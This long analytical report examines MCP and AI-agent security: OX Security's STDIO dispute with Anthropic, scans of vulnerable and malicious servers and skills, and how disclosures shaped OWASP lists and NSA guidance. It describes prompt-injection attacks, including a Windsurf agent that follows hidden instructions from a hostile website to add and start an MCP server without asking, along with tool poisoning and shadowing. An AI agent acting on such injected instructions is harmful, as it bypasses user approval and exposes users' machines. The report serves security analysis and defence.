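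All ten flaws belong to products that use the SDK, not to the SDK itself. A company that runs LiteLLM can look up its version and update it, but a developer who starts a new application with the same SDK gets no alert. Under the Model Context Protocol's security policy, the maintainers obtain CVEs for the SDKs through GitHub when they publish an advisory, so a report they reject doesn't normally get a CVE that way.

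Because the SDKs share designs, the policy also says that whoever receives a report about one SDK checks whether the others have the same flaw, so that all can publish fixes together. This procedure would have suited OX's finding if the maintainers had accepted it as a flaw.

### What OX demonstrated and what it estimated

OX ran its own commands on six live platforms with paying customers. One was Letta AI, a service for building agents. Its web page let users connect only to remote servers, but the software behind the page also accepted the STDIO type. The researchers logged in, intercepted a request from their own browser and changed the connection type, and Letta's production servers ran their command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes this and three other cases, each with a different weakness:

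- LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, gave a session token to any visitor, so an attacker could submit a command without an account. Its developers designed it for local use, but OX found 915 copies that were open to the internet. OX reported the flaw on 11 January and received its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March.
- Flowise, a similar tool, permitted only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got past both checks in one step, by using an option of a permitted launcher program that makes it run any other command.
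- Windsurf, a code editor, let its agent change the MCP configuration file. A hostile website could show a person one text and send Windsurf another, with hidden instructions to add a new server. Windsurf edited the file and started the "server" without asking.

OX called the Windsurf attack "zero-click", but that is fair only for what happened after the victim visited a site and copied a prompt from it. Even so, Windsurf skipped the approval step that Cursor and Anthropic based their replies on.

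OX also submitted a harmless test listing to 11 registries. Nine of them, including LobeHub and Cursor Directory, published it without a security review. GitHub rejected it and Cline did not respond, according to TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. OX described the nine as "poisoned". The trial showed that an attacker could have published a listing on those nine registries, but it did not measure how many people would have installed it or how quickly a registry would have removed a harmful listing after a complaint.

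The larger figures are estimates. OX counted 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, and extrapolated from them to "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances. That is about 27 estimated instances for each one counted, so the total depends mostly on how OX scaled up. A server that anyone can reach is also not necessarily one that a stranger can control, since the LiteLLM flaw, for example, requires a login. (OX's later marketing dropped the "up to" and advertised OX Security's finding as "200K+ exposed servers".)

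The figure of 150 million downloads has a different weakness. It appears to be the rounded sum of 73 million for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. FastMCP depends on the SDK, so one installation can count twice, and automated downloads inflate the total further, as they usually do. The total also includes programs that the flaw doesn't endanger because they only ever run a fixed command.

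### Who should check the command

VentureBeat sets out Anthropic's side of the argument without input from Anthropic. The STDIO transport exists to start local programs, so it has to be able to start whichever one the user chooses. Someone who can write the configuration file already has permission to run commands on that machine and gains nothing by running them through MCP. VentureBeat adds that restrictions would either break the transport or move the attack one step further along. A software developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* explained that if the SDK accepted only approved commands, an attacker could use one to start a server containing the harmful code.

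The protocol's security policy follows the same reasoning. A malicious local server can run any code once someone starts it, and the maintainers state that the transport "is not a sandbox". The security firm Cantina points out that the official guidance also lists arbitrary code execution among the direct risks of local servers.

*If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) makes the most detailed case against OX's framing. Many programming tools read a command from a file and run it. For example, npm runs installation commands that a package's author wrote, and Jupyter, a program for interactive coding, has started its language engines from a command in a configuration file since about 2015. Some tools ask for less approval than MCP clients do. Visual Studio Code, for instance, can run one kind of setup command as soon as a developer opens a project that contains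 it.

Hirschberg uses a flaw in Git to explain what he would count as a vulnerability. Git automatically runs scripts in a certain folder, which nobody considers a vulnerability. In 2024, however, researchers found that a hostile project could add its own script to that folder while a developer was copying the project. Git's maintainers treated this as a serious flaw because a stranger's input had reached a place reserved for the machine's owner. By the same test, LangFlow and Letta AI had vulnerabilities, but the SDK did not.

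OX's main answer is that tens of thousands of developers can't all be expected to discover the danger independently and get the check right. "Developers are not security engineers", its researchers wrote. Rees similarly told VentureBeat that a failure is no longer a developer's mistake once it appears in so many separate products. OX thinks that AI coding assistants make the problem worse, because they write the connecting code quickly and rarely check the library underneath. The mistake recurs across the ten products on OX's list, but the list doesn't measure what share of developers make it.

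Anthropic's argument holds for a laptop on which only the owner edits the configuration, but not for a website that lets visitors supply the configuration, because those visitors have no permission to run commands on the host. The website's developer made that mistake, but a safer library could have made it less likely.

Coding agents raise a harder problem. Hirschberg concedes that all tools of this kind rely on a person reviewing the file before the computer acts on it. An agent can write the file itself after reading a hostile web page, as Windsurf's did. Permission to edit a file and permission to run commands used to belong to the same person, but with an agent they can be separate. He considers this a problem for programming tools in general and objects to OX treating it as Anthropic's alone.

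One of the changes OX proposed was a list of permitted commands in the SDK, which OX said would protect every product built on the SDK at once. OX's own successful attack on Flowise undermines that claim. The attack abused a launcher that is commonly used to start legitimate MCP servers, so a list in the SDK would probably have to permit it too.

A second proposal was to make the SDK block arbitrary commands unless the developer set an option with an alarming name. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks that this would keep the protocol useful. Code-checking software could also search for the option. But the SDK receives only a string of text, with no indication of whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, so a developer who copied the option from an example would be no safer than before.

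OX also suggested manifest-only execution, in which an application can start only servers that its developer has defined in advance. This would have prevented the attacks through web forms, but users could no longer add their own servers. Hirschberg prefers the approach of direnv, a tool that requires the user to approve a file's exact contents, and to approve them again after any edit. That would have interrupted the Windsurf attack, provided the agent couldn't give the approval itself.

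Anthropic's argument that the SDK contains no vulnerability is stronger than OX's case against it, but OX argues more convincingly that a safer default was available. As of May 2026, the edited guidance was still the only protocol-level change, according to VentureBeat. The July revision left more of the security work to developers, and Kale notes that a new 12-month deprecation policy will keep it in place until at least mid-2027. Responsibility is also less clear because Anthropic gave the protocol away but, as Tom's Hardware reported, still maintained the SDKs in April.

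### How AI vendors' policies treat such reports

Refusals like Anthropic's occur across the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied what AI companies promise to people who report flaws. They drew 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, then searched each company's website, the wider web and the main platforms for bug bounties, which are payments for reported flaws. They found 168 companies with a policy or at least a security contact. The other 96, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting flaws.

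The researchers then classified every passage that concerned AI. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and mostly agreed. One coded the rest. They sorted the companies into three groups. "Proactive" vendors, 17% of the total, explained which AI reports they wanted. "Silent" vendors, 44%, accepted reports but did not mention AI. The remaining 39% were "restrictive", meaning that they either excluded AI flaws or had no channel for reports. Of these 103 companies, 96 had no channel and only about seven had a policy that excluded AI flaws.

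Where policies did mention AI, acceptance depended on the kind of harm. Every policy that listed unauthorised access to data as an AI flaw accepted it. Ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted it, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its maker's rules) accepted that. Google's explanation was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. A finder therefore does better to show confidential files leaving a company, as Aim's proof did, than to show a model following a bad instruction.

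Eight vendors excluded some reports because the impact was too small, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Others said the behaviour could not be reproduced consistently or patched. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting many individual reports, but they leave nobody responsible for attacks that pass through several companies' products.

Vendors with supportive disclosure policies may still dispute a report. Piao and colleagues placed Anthropic and Google among the nine most supportive vendors, yet both declined to fix what OX reported. The study measured written promises, so it can't show how companies handle the reports they receive. It also drew on products prominent enough for Gartner to list, while many MCP servers come from individuals or small projects, which are probably even less likely to have a policy. The protocol maintainers' security group offers a contact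 point for people who have reported a flaw in the maintainers' own code but can't reach the right maintainer.

### Firms that find flaws and sell protection

OX Security's account of the STDIO problem ends by describing its own products, much as Invariant's notification on tool poisoning did. One OX product now detects unsafe STDIO settings in code written by AI, and another finds them in a customer's existing code. When it was published in April, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* also promoted a webinar on "Anthropic's MCP Failure" and included a button for starting a free trial.

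A published flaw is useful advertising for the security firm that found it because buyers have trouble judging security software. To them, a product that has stopped every attack looks the same as one that nobody has attacked. Economists use the term "market for lemons", after used cars with hidden defects, for a market in which sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers don't. Good sellers need evidence that buyers can check and weak competitors can't easily copy. A CVE for which Microsoft thanks the firm is evidence of that sort, although it shows the skill of the firm's researchers rather than the quality of its product.

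The incentive affects which flaws firms look for and how they describe them. Hirschberg calls OX's research solid but its title a marketing choice, since a report on Jupyter's configuration files would have attracted far less attention than one on Anthropic's. OX published about a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model for finding flaws in other people's software, and its report explicitly made the comparison. Firms also gain little from announcing that they found nothing wrong with a product, so published flaws are a poor guide to how safe the average product is.

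The same incentive leads firms to do work that might not otherwise happen. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research finding that bug bounties increase the number of reports, often at a lower cost than a vendor's own security work. But only 40% of the AI vendors they studied ran one, and only 33 programmes published what they would pay for AI flaws. Projects such as GPT Researcher give their software away and are unlikely to have much money for outside testing. OX could recover the cost of more than 30 private reports through sales. The patches benefit everyone who uses LiteLLM, Bisheng or DocsGPT, whether or not they buy anything from OX.

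Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, has also reported flaws in servers, and universities have tested MCP clients, but they haven't matched the scale of OX's effort. Buyers will also find little written about the STDIO dispute by people with nothing to sell. Hirschberg's company, ARMO, sells security software, and he recommends the kind of runtime detection that such firms provide. The flyingpenguin blogger, who sided with OX, used the same article to promote a gateway he had built.

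Kevin Curran, an outside expert and professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Infosecurity Magazine that OX had exposed "a shocking gap" and had been right to publish. He was quoted in the magazine's article *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, but he was giving his opinion and had not tested the flaw himself.

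## How many MCP servers and add-ons are dangerous

Published estimates of the share of dangerous MCP servers run from almost none to more than 80%, partly because "dangerous" can mean several things. A vulnerable server contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit, while a malicious one does harm that its developer intended. An exposed server accepts connections from strangers, which may be accidental or deliberate. The fake Postmark package was malicious and Google's database server was only vulnerable, but a headline figure could include both.

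Researchers also count different things. A package in a registry may have no users or thousands of installations, and a server may offer one tool or a hundred. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 8,401 valid projects from six marketplaces and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned. A survey that counts packages gives a flaw in one of these low-value or abandoned projects the same weight as a flaw in GitHub's official server.

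### Scans of published code

The easiest way to examine thousands of servers is static analysis, in which a program searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,899 open-source servers this way, 343 from the official collection and the rest from GitHub. It used SonarQube, a general code checker, and found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers, most often a password or key left in the code. It also used mcp-scan, a scanner Invariant Labs built for MCP, and reported tool poisoning in 5.5%.

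The 7.2% is poor evidence that MCP servers are safer than other software. Hasan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found security problems in at least 46% of Python packages, but the two studies used different tools.

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 entries collected from six registries in mid-2025. Li and Gao scanned code from only four of the registries, and their program could extract tools from about 31,000 entries in those four. The vulnerable servers are 2.7% of those 31,000 entries. Their share of all 67,057 entries, 1.2%, is too low because it counts entries that were never scanned. Both totals include duplicates, since some servers appear in more than one registry. Li and Gao checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand, and in 37 of them a tool passed its input straight to a dangerous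 function, such as one that runs text as code.

Li and Gao also found 516 listings that a stranger could take over because the linked GitHub account name was free to claim. Many registries store only a link to GitHub, and the link stays up after the owner deletes or renames the account. GitHub later lets someone else claim the old name. An attacker who did so could publish a hostile server there, and the registry entry would look the same as before.

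### A census of the official registry

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, copied the entire official MCP Registry in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of its 21,643 servers. A scanner with 31 search patterns found at least one high-severity problem in 11.1% of those 14,353 servers. Kraishan then measured how often the scanner was right and lowered the estimate to about 7.6%.

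Most of that 7.6% comes from exposed servers. An estimated 6.8% of servers listen for connections from any network address, switch authentication off or let any website send them requests. Some of these probably run behind a company firewall, which wouldn't show in the source code.

The correction depends on precision, the share of flagged items that are truly dangerous. Kraishan took 42 flags from each of seven classes of problem, read the code behind all 294 and judged 165 to be real. That gives a precision of 0.56, so 100 flags spread evenly over the classes would contain about 56 real problems and 44 false alarms. The classes differ greatly, however. Multiplying the number of servers flagged in each class by its precision gives the number that probably have the problem:

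| Class of problem | Real problems per 100 flags | Servers flagged | Servers probably affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency with no fixed version | 93 | 425 | 395 |
| Passing on a caller's credentials | 79 | 98 | 77 |
| Exposure without authentication | 71 | 1,373 | 981 |
| Fetching unchecked web addresses | 71 | 191 | 136 |
| Careless handling of secrets | 38 | 99 | 38 |
| Overly broad permissions | 24 | 127 | 30 |
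| Command injection | 17 | 152 | 25 |

A pattern search usually identifies a missing version number correctly because the problem is visible in a single line. For command injection, the search can find where a program runs a system command, but not whether untrusted input reaches that command, because it doesn't follow data through the program. In the two classes that depend most on data flow, only 17 to 24 of every 100 flags are real, and the raw count for command injection overstates the problem sixfold.

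The pooled figure of 0.56 is also slightly misleading, because Kraishan sampled every class equally. In practice, the exposure class supplies more than half of the flags and has fairly high precision. Weighting each class by the number of servers flagged gives about 68 real problems per 100 flags.

The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the problems that the scanner missed. Kraishan read 120 files that the scanner hadn't flagged and found a real problem in two (1.7%). At that rate, the roughly 249,000 files scanned would include about 4,000 with undetected problems. Two cases are too few to support that number, but they suggest that 7.6% is an underestimate. The precision figures are also uncertain because only one person judged the samples.

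### How common tool poisoning is

Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning, and Kraishan calculated from all 14,353 servers that the true rate was at most 0.027%. But the scanner had recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories, and applying the same formula to those gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of which were demonstrations published by researchers or teachers.

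Both results are far below the 5.5% that Hasan and colleagues reported, probably because honest descriptions often contain instructions to the model. Li and Gao give the example of an email tool whose description includes an instruction, under the heading "Important", to use a second tool to remove each message from the inbox after processing it. A strict scanner may flag this, although the developer was only explaining how the tools work together.

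Pattern searches miss instructions in unusual wording, and a server's operator can send a remote client a different description from the one in the published code. OX Security also found malicious servers, so the true number isn't zero. Even so, openly poisoned descriptions appear to be very rare in the official registry, despite the attention they have received since Invariant's first demonstration.

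### Servers that change silently

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About 51% had changed their registry description, packages or web address. In 40.6% of the servers, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the text or destination behind them changed. Usually the developer had only rewritten the description.

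The more worrying cases are 370 servers, 4.2% of the total, that kept their name but moved to a different host. Someone who approved a server under that name could end up sending data to an unfamiliar host. Kraishan expects most were routine moves between hosting companies, but the registry offers no way to distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so the census couldn't detect the kind of rug pull that Invariant demonstrated. At least half of the servers that visibly changed did so on the day of their first release, which looks more like developers correcting early mistakes than attackers waiting to gain trust.

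Silent changes may still be a useful warning sign. Servers with them had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding, probably because careless developers produce both. GitHub stars, which many users rely on, were less informative. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity findings, at 7.5%, but popularity made little consistent difference among the rest.

### Tests on running servers

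Source code doesn't show how an operator has configured a server, so Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers that anyone could reach over the internet. In July 2026 Padilla gathered thousands of candidate addresses from eleven sources, confirmed 640 as MCP servers and sent test attacks to 414. After checking the results by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers. One document-search server passed its input unchecked to a database, and a crafted query returned far more text than a normal one.

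Padilla's evidence about another server is weaker. Padilla asked it to fetch the address of its cloud provider's metadata service, and it took 11.9 seconds to answer instead of the usual 0.3. Padilla inferred that cloud credentials were accessible. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a failed connection can also take a long time.

The study's best-known figure, that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, sounds worse than it is because a server can lack OAuth and still require a password or an API key. In one of Padilla's scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential. Padilla also says the study's tests covered only servers with no authentication requirement, so a low rate of OAuth was almost guaranteed. Most of the working servers that Sohail reached through registry listings required a login.

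Padilla also counted 687 tools that offered to run system commands without any access control. The count relies mainly on the tools' names, such as "run_command", and their descriptions. Some may run commands in a sandbox built for that purpose, where a stranger could do little damage.

Counts of reachable servers go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were no longer reachable three days later. The scanning company Censys found about 21,000 in May, so Padilla's 640 servers are a small part of the total and may not be typical.

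Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, ran servers on their own machine and attacked the tools directly. ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software large numbers of unusual inputs and watches for failures. Most fuzzers look for crashes, so they would miss a file tool that hands over a password file without crashing. ToFu uses a tool's description to work out what each input represents, such as a file path or a web address, and which limits should apply. For example, it records a violation if a tool that should only read files in one folder opens a file elsewhere.

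The researchers started with 13,875 catalogue records and ended with 273 servers on which at least one tool ran successfully. ToFu reported 508 possible vulnerabilities. The researchers rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 vulnerabilities on 118 servers.

That is 43% of the servers, several times the rate in any of the code scans. Running a tool can reveal problems that a pattern search misses, but the sample also differs, containing only servers with at least ten GitHub stars, written in Python or JavaScript, that worked without an outside account or database. The test is often described as covering 3,405 tools, but that is how many the servers offered, and only about 1,500 ran in each of three repeat experiments. A server whose tools didn't run could still be vulnerable.

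The 253 cases vary in severity, so the kinds of flaw matter more than the total. In 115 cases, a tool repeated hostile input in its output without making it safe, and in 58, an attacker could write misleading lines into a log. Both flaws are usually less serious than the one found in 64 cases, where a caller could reach files outside the permitted folder. Only three cases let a caller run system commands.

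Ananto and colleagues also assume that an attacker can control what a model sends to a tool. To support this, they asked a model to repeat a piece of text, and the software around the model read the repeated text as a tool call. This attack worked in all six agent frameworks they tried, but they did not carry out a complete attack through an agent for each of the 253 flaws.

They also ran five other detection methods on the same 273 servers, and the number flagged ranged from 46 to 119 depending on the method.

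### Malicious skills

Researchers have confirmed more malicious skills than malicious MCP servers. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious by observing their behaviour. A single actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity, and the platforms removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills. Two researchers read each of the 620 and confirmed 400 as malicious, or roughly 0.27% of all the skills scanned.

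Cisco's figure is about a hundred times higher. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco said in March 2026 that a campaign called ClawHavoc had placed more than 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, roughly 20% of its contents. Both figures could be right, because publishing a skill takes almost no effort, so one group can flood a single registry while the average across many registries stays low. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 703 malicious skills from ClawHub came from a few large campaigns, and that most used the same methods as ordinary malicious packages.

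A user's risk therefore depends heavily on which registry they use and when. It also depends on how many people install the malicious skills, which could be very few if the skills are obvious copies with no reviews.

### Vulnerabilities with CVE records

A CVE record is better evidence than a scanner's flag, because someone has reported a particular flaw in a particular product. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched for MCP records up to February 2026 and found 119. Eleven were duplicates, reserved or rejected. In another 72, "MCP" meant something else, such as a type of chip packaging. Eight more mentioned the protocol only in passing and four were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

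A keyword search would thus have overstated the number of MCP vulnerabilities almost fivefold. But 24 is too low, because the list omits CVE-2025-49596, a critical flaw in the official MCP Inspector that He and colleagues mention elsewhere in their paper. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports a similar search from the same month, which returned 116 records. That paper kept 35 that concerned open-source servers, while He and colleagues counted only 11 vulnerabilities in servers.

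Of the 24 flaws, 21 had a critical or high rating. That share is a poor guide to how severe the typical flaw is, since people are more likely to report serious ones. The total is probably small partly because few people had looked. Padilla, working alone, later filed 68 advisories in about ten weeks.

### Vendors' counts

Security vendors tend to publish much higher rates. Practical DevSecOps' *MCP Security Statistics 2026 Report* (2026) gathers several of them. Enkrypt AI found critical vulnerabilities in 33% of 1,000 servers, and AgentSeal reported at least one security finding in 66% of 1,808. The highest figure is from Endor Labs, which found that 82% of 2,614 servers use file operations "prone to" path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside a permitted folder. Any server that works with files may use such operations, even if it checks every path correctly.

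Two common flaws, command injection and the unchecked fetching of web addresses (SSRF), allow a closer comparison:

| Source | Servers examined | Command injection | SSRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan, corrected for false alarms | 14,353 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Ananto and colleagues, checked by hand | 273 | at most 1.1% | at most 2.6% |
| Padilla, before checking by hand | 414 | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Equixly, cited by Practical DevSecOps | not given | 43% | 30% |
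| BlueRock, cited by Practical DevSecOps | over 7,000 | not given | 36.7% |

The definitions differ somewhat (Padilla's command injection includes attacks on databases, for example), and the samples differ a lot. But the bottom two rows of the table come from vendors, and the top two come from researchers who removed false alarms. The vendors may have chosen riskier servers or used better tests, but unchecked flags could explain much of the gap.

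One vendor, the security company Trend Micro, did publish its checks. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes how the company used language models to search more than 19,000 MCP repositories. A first agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass reduced them to just over 15,000. The researchers drew 2,287 at random and gave them to an agent built on another company's model, which kept 438. They then read those 438 themselves and judged 93 exploitable.

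So about 4% of the flags in the sample were confirmed as real. Oliveira and Fiser then applied this 4% to the 19,000 repositories and estimated that about 770 were vulnerable. Their openness about the method makes it possible to see that this was a mistake, because 4% is a share of flags, not repositories. Applied to the 15,000 flags, it gives about 610 vulnerabilities in fewer repositories, since some have more than one. The true total could be higher, because the last agent may have thrown out real flaws that nobody then checked.

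Most vendors' figures can't be examined in this way. AIR cites a catalogue of 17,800 add-ons with 6.7 million installs. To check this, an outsider would need the list of add-ons and their versions, the date of the count and the rule for including each one. If AIR calls some of them dangerous, independent reviewers would also have to read a random sample of those it flagged and those it passed. The number of installs needs a separate source. The average is 376 per add-on, but a few popular ones probably account for most of the total, and automated systems may have made many of the installs. OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances would need similar checks.

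### From flaws to actual harm

None of these figures measures how many people lost data or money. A flaw does damage only if someone runs the server, an attacker gets input to it, and the server has access to something worth stealing. The code scans show only that a flaw probably exists. Padilla's tests show that a stranger could reach some of the flaws, but Padilla deliberately took no data and did not look for earlier break-ins.

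Flawed tools can cause damage. Ananto and colleagues reported that during the ToFu experiments, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened. Both happened on the researchers' own machine, in response to thousands of inputs designed to cause trouble. Such inputs would be much rarer in ordinary use.

The share of dangerous servers may also be a poor guide to the amount of harm. The fake Postmark package would make up less than 0.01% of a registry with 20,000 entries, yet it copied every email that passed through it. Hundreds of servers with log-injection flaws may never hurt anyone. To estimate losses, researchers would have to follow a known group of installations over time and record what went wrong. A company can use the existing studies to decide which mistakes to look for first, but not to estimate how much money a security product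 would save.

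## What disclosures have changed

Disclosures have led to patches and have also influenced how registries, standards groups, researchers and governments treat the risks of AI agents. Microsoft patched EchoLeak and thanked Aim Labs for finding it, so the disclosure clearly led to the patch. It is much harder to show that a published flaw led an agency to issue guidance or a company to buy a security product, because other events also encouraged such decisions.

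### Registries

The cause is also clear when researchers report a malicious skill and a registry removes it, as happened with the 157 skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* confirmed as malicious.

Two skill registries, ClawHub and Skills.sh, now show scanner verdicts on their listings, where users can see them before installing a skill. Publicity about the ClawHavoc campaign, which flooded ClawHub with malicious skills, may have helped persuade ClawHub to add the verdicts, but the campaign alone gave it a reason to act. A pass can give users false comfort, because it means only that the scanner found nothing. In early 2026, nine of 11 MCP registries published OX Security's test listing without a security review.

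### Lists of risks that sellers help to write

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes "Top 10" lists of software risks, which many companies use for training and testing. In December 2025, its generative AI project released a list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025), with contributions from more than 100 experts. The risks include attackers redirecting an agent's goals, misuse of its tools and abuse of its identity and permissions.

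Security firms play a large part in this work. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) named Keren Katz of the security software company Tenable and John Sotiropoulos of the IT company Kainos as co-leads. In *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, Otto (2026) describes Zenity's research team as another co-leader. The original OWASP release quoted Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury only as a supporter, so the team may have taken on the role later.

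In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced F5 and WitnessAI as Gold Sponsors and presented an expanded directory of security products. Three months later, F5 agreed to buy Zenity, so a sponsor may soon own one of the firms that help lead the project's work.

Sellers use the lists as advertising. Zenity's guide, *The OWASP GenAI Security Project presents the Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explains how its platform can reduce the listed risks. The company HUMAN promoted its product AgenticTrust in an endorsement published with the agentic list. Practical DevSecOps sells a certification that teaches every category of a second OWASP list, the MCP Top 10. Its four-week plan for working through that list includes a runtime proxy in week three and an identity gateway in week four. The list was still a beta version in pilot testing in November 2026, according to OWASP.

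None of this shows that the risks are invented. Sellers investigate attacks as part of their business, and few other organisations would pay staff to write free guidance. A board with members from NIST (the US standards agency), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute also reviewed the agentic list.

For the 2026 edition of OWASP's older list, which covers applications built on language models, contributors checked the experts' ranking of risks against thousands of real incidents. Bargury said that the two agreed most clearly on "excessive agency", which roughly means giving an agent more power than its job requires and now ranks third. The comparison can't include incidents that nobody detected or reported, but it makes it harder for sellers to promote a risk that rarely causes trouble.

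Sellers' interests probably affect the remedies more than the risks. Two of the ten MCP entries, missing logs and servers that staff set up without approval, are gaps that security firms sell products to fill. Both are real problems, but a company could also reduce them by connecting fewer servers. Bargury's advice on excessive agency is to limit what a fooled agent can reach, which doesn't necessarily require a new product either.

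The agentic list is only loosely linked to particular disclosures. Sotiropoulos described it as grounded in real attacks, but the release doesn't name any. The MCP list has a firmer link because its third entry is tool poisoning, a term from Invariant Labs. OWASP broadens the term to include tampering with a tool or its output, as well as its description.

### Names that passed into research

Researchers have also adopted firms' categories. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) sort the threats to MCP into 38 types. They searched the protocol for anything an attacker could control, compared the results with existing lists, and kept only threats that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in real use. They credit Invariant with being the first to identify rug pulls, and name the security firms CyberArk and Reco AI among the sources for other types. These credits are strong evidence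 that firms shaped the research.

CyberArk showed that an attacker can hide instructions in the descriptions a server supplies for a tool's individual inputs. A scanner that reads only the tool's main description will miss them.

Names have spread faster than agreement about what they mean. Researchers and vendors now use "shadow" for at least four things:

- Invariant's shadowing, in which text from a hostile server changes how the model uses an honest tool from another server.
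- Cross-server tool shadowing, in Shen and colleagues' list, in which a hostile server takes the place of an honest tool by using the same name.
- Shadow servers in OWASP's sense, which staff have set up without approval and which may be harmless.
- Shadow servers in Shen and colleagues' sense, taken from Reco AI, which secretly intercept or copy tool calls.

Requiring every tool to have a unique name would stop the second but not the first. Buyers therefore need to ask what a product that "detects shadowing" looks for.

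Mistakes have spread too. Shen and colleagues describe attackers who put malicious files in public GitHub repositories in early 2025 and used them to steal private data, a case they treat as confirmed in production. This is almost certainly Invariant's GitHub experiment, in which the researchers attacked only their own account. Shen and colleagues cite Docker for the case, so the details may have changed before they reached the paper. The mistake doesn't undermine their filter for real evidence, which accepts laboratory attacks, but it would lead readers to believe that attackers had stolen someone else's data.

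Merge.dev is credited with finding that 30% of tested servers were vulnerable to server-side request forgery, but Practical DevSecOps attributes the same percentage to Equixly. If both figures come from one measurement, the two citations make it look independently confirmed.

### Government guidance

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US (CISA, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other solutions to repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. They want companies to handle AI security within their existing security programmes rather than as a separate discipline. Firms that sell separate products for agents have little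 reason to give this advice.

The six agencies share many of the vendors' concerns. They warn that models are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that security tools for agents have gaps. But many of their examples are invented, such as one in which an attacker compromises a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's broad permissions to approve payments. These examples don't show whether any particular disclosure influenced the agencies.

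The evidence is much stronger for the guidance on MCP that the US National Security Agency (NSA) released on 20 May. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026) gives six examples of security problems and cites research by at least one company for five of them. Invariant supplied sources for three: the GitHub attack, the WhatsApp attack and hostile output that passes from one agent to another. HiddenLayer supplied one on tool inputs that expose data, and Oligo, another security firm, supplied one on the critical flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers. For the sixth example, tools with clashing names, the only source is an academic paper.

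These citations show that the NSA drew its examples from disclosures, but not that disclosures prompted the guidance. The NSA might have written it anyway because the protocol had spread so quickly. The 25 works cited do not include OX's report, which described a similar danger, outside input that reaches a point where a computer will run it. That report appeared only five weeks before the guidance, which may have been too late for it to be included.

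The NSA also changed the GitHub case in retelling it. It kept the main lesson, that the agent had access to too many repositories, but wrote that "malicious or compromised tools" could read private content. The tool in Invariant's experiment was neither malicious nor compromised, so a company that responded by vetting its tools would still be exposed.

The NSA's recommendations are mixed news for sellers. The agency advises organisations to scan their networks for open or vulnerable MCP servers and names four scanners, though it says this is not an endorsement. It describes proxies that inspect MCP traffic as limited and still maturing, and urges caution in using them with sensitive data. Much of its other advice relies on ordinary measures, such as running tools in a sandbox, filtering outgoing connections and choosing servers that someone still maintains.

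Vendors soon cited the guidance as support. In *The NSA Just Confirmed Enterprise Deployments are Outpacing Their Own Security*, published in July on the website of CData, which sells data-connection software, Johnson (2026) presented it as formal recognition of what practitioners had seen for a year. "Confirmed" is too strong, because the NSA took most of its examples from published research, much of it by firms that sell protection, and doesn't describe any tests of its own. The agency judged the firms' findings credible enough to repeat, which gives buyers some reason to trust them, but its guidance isn't independent evidence.

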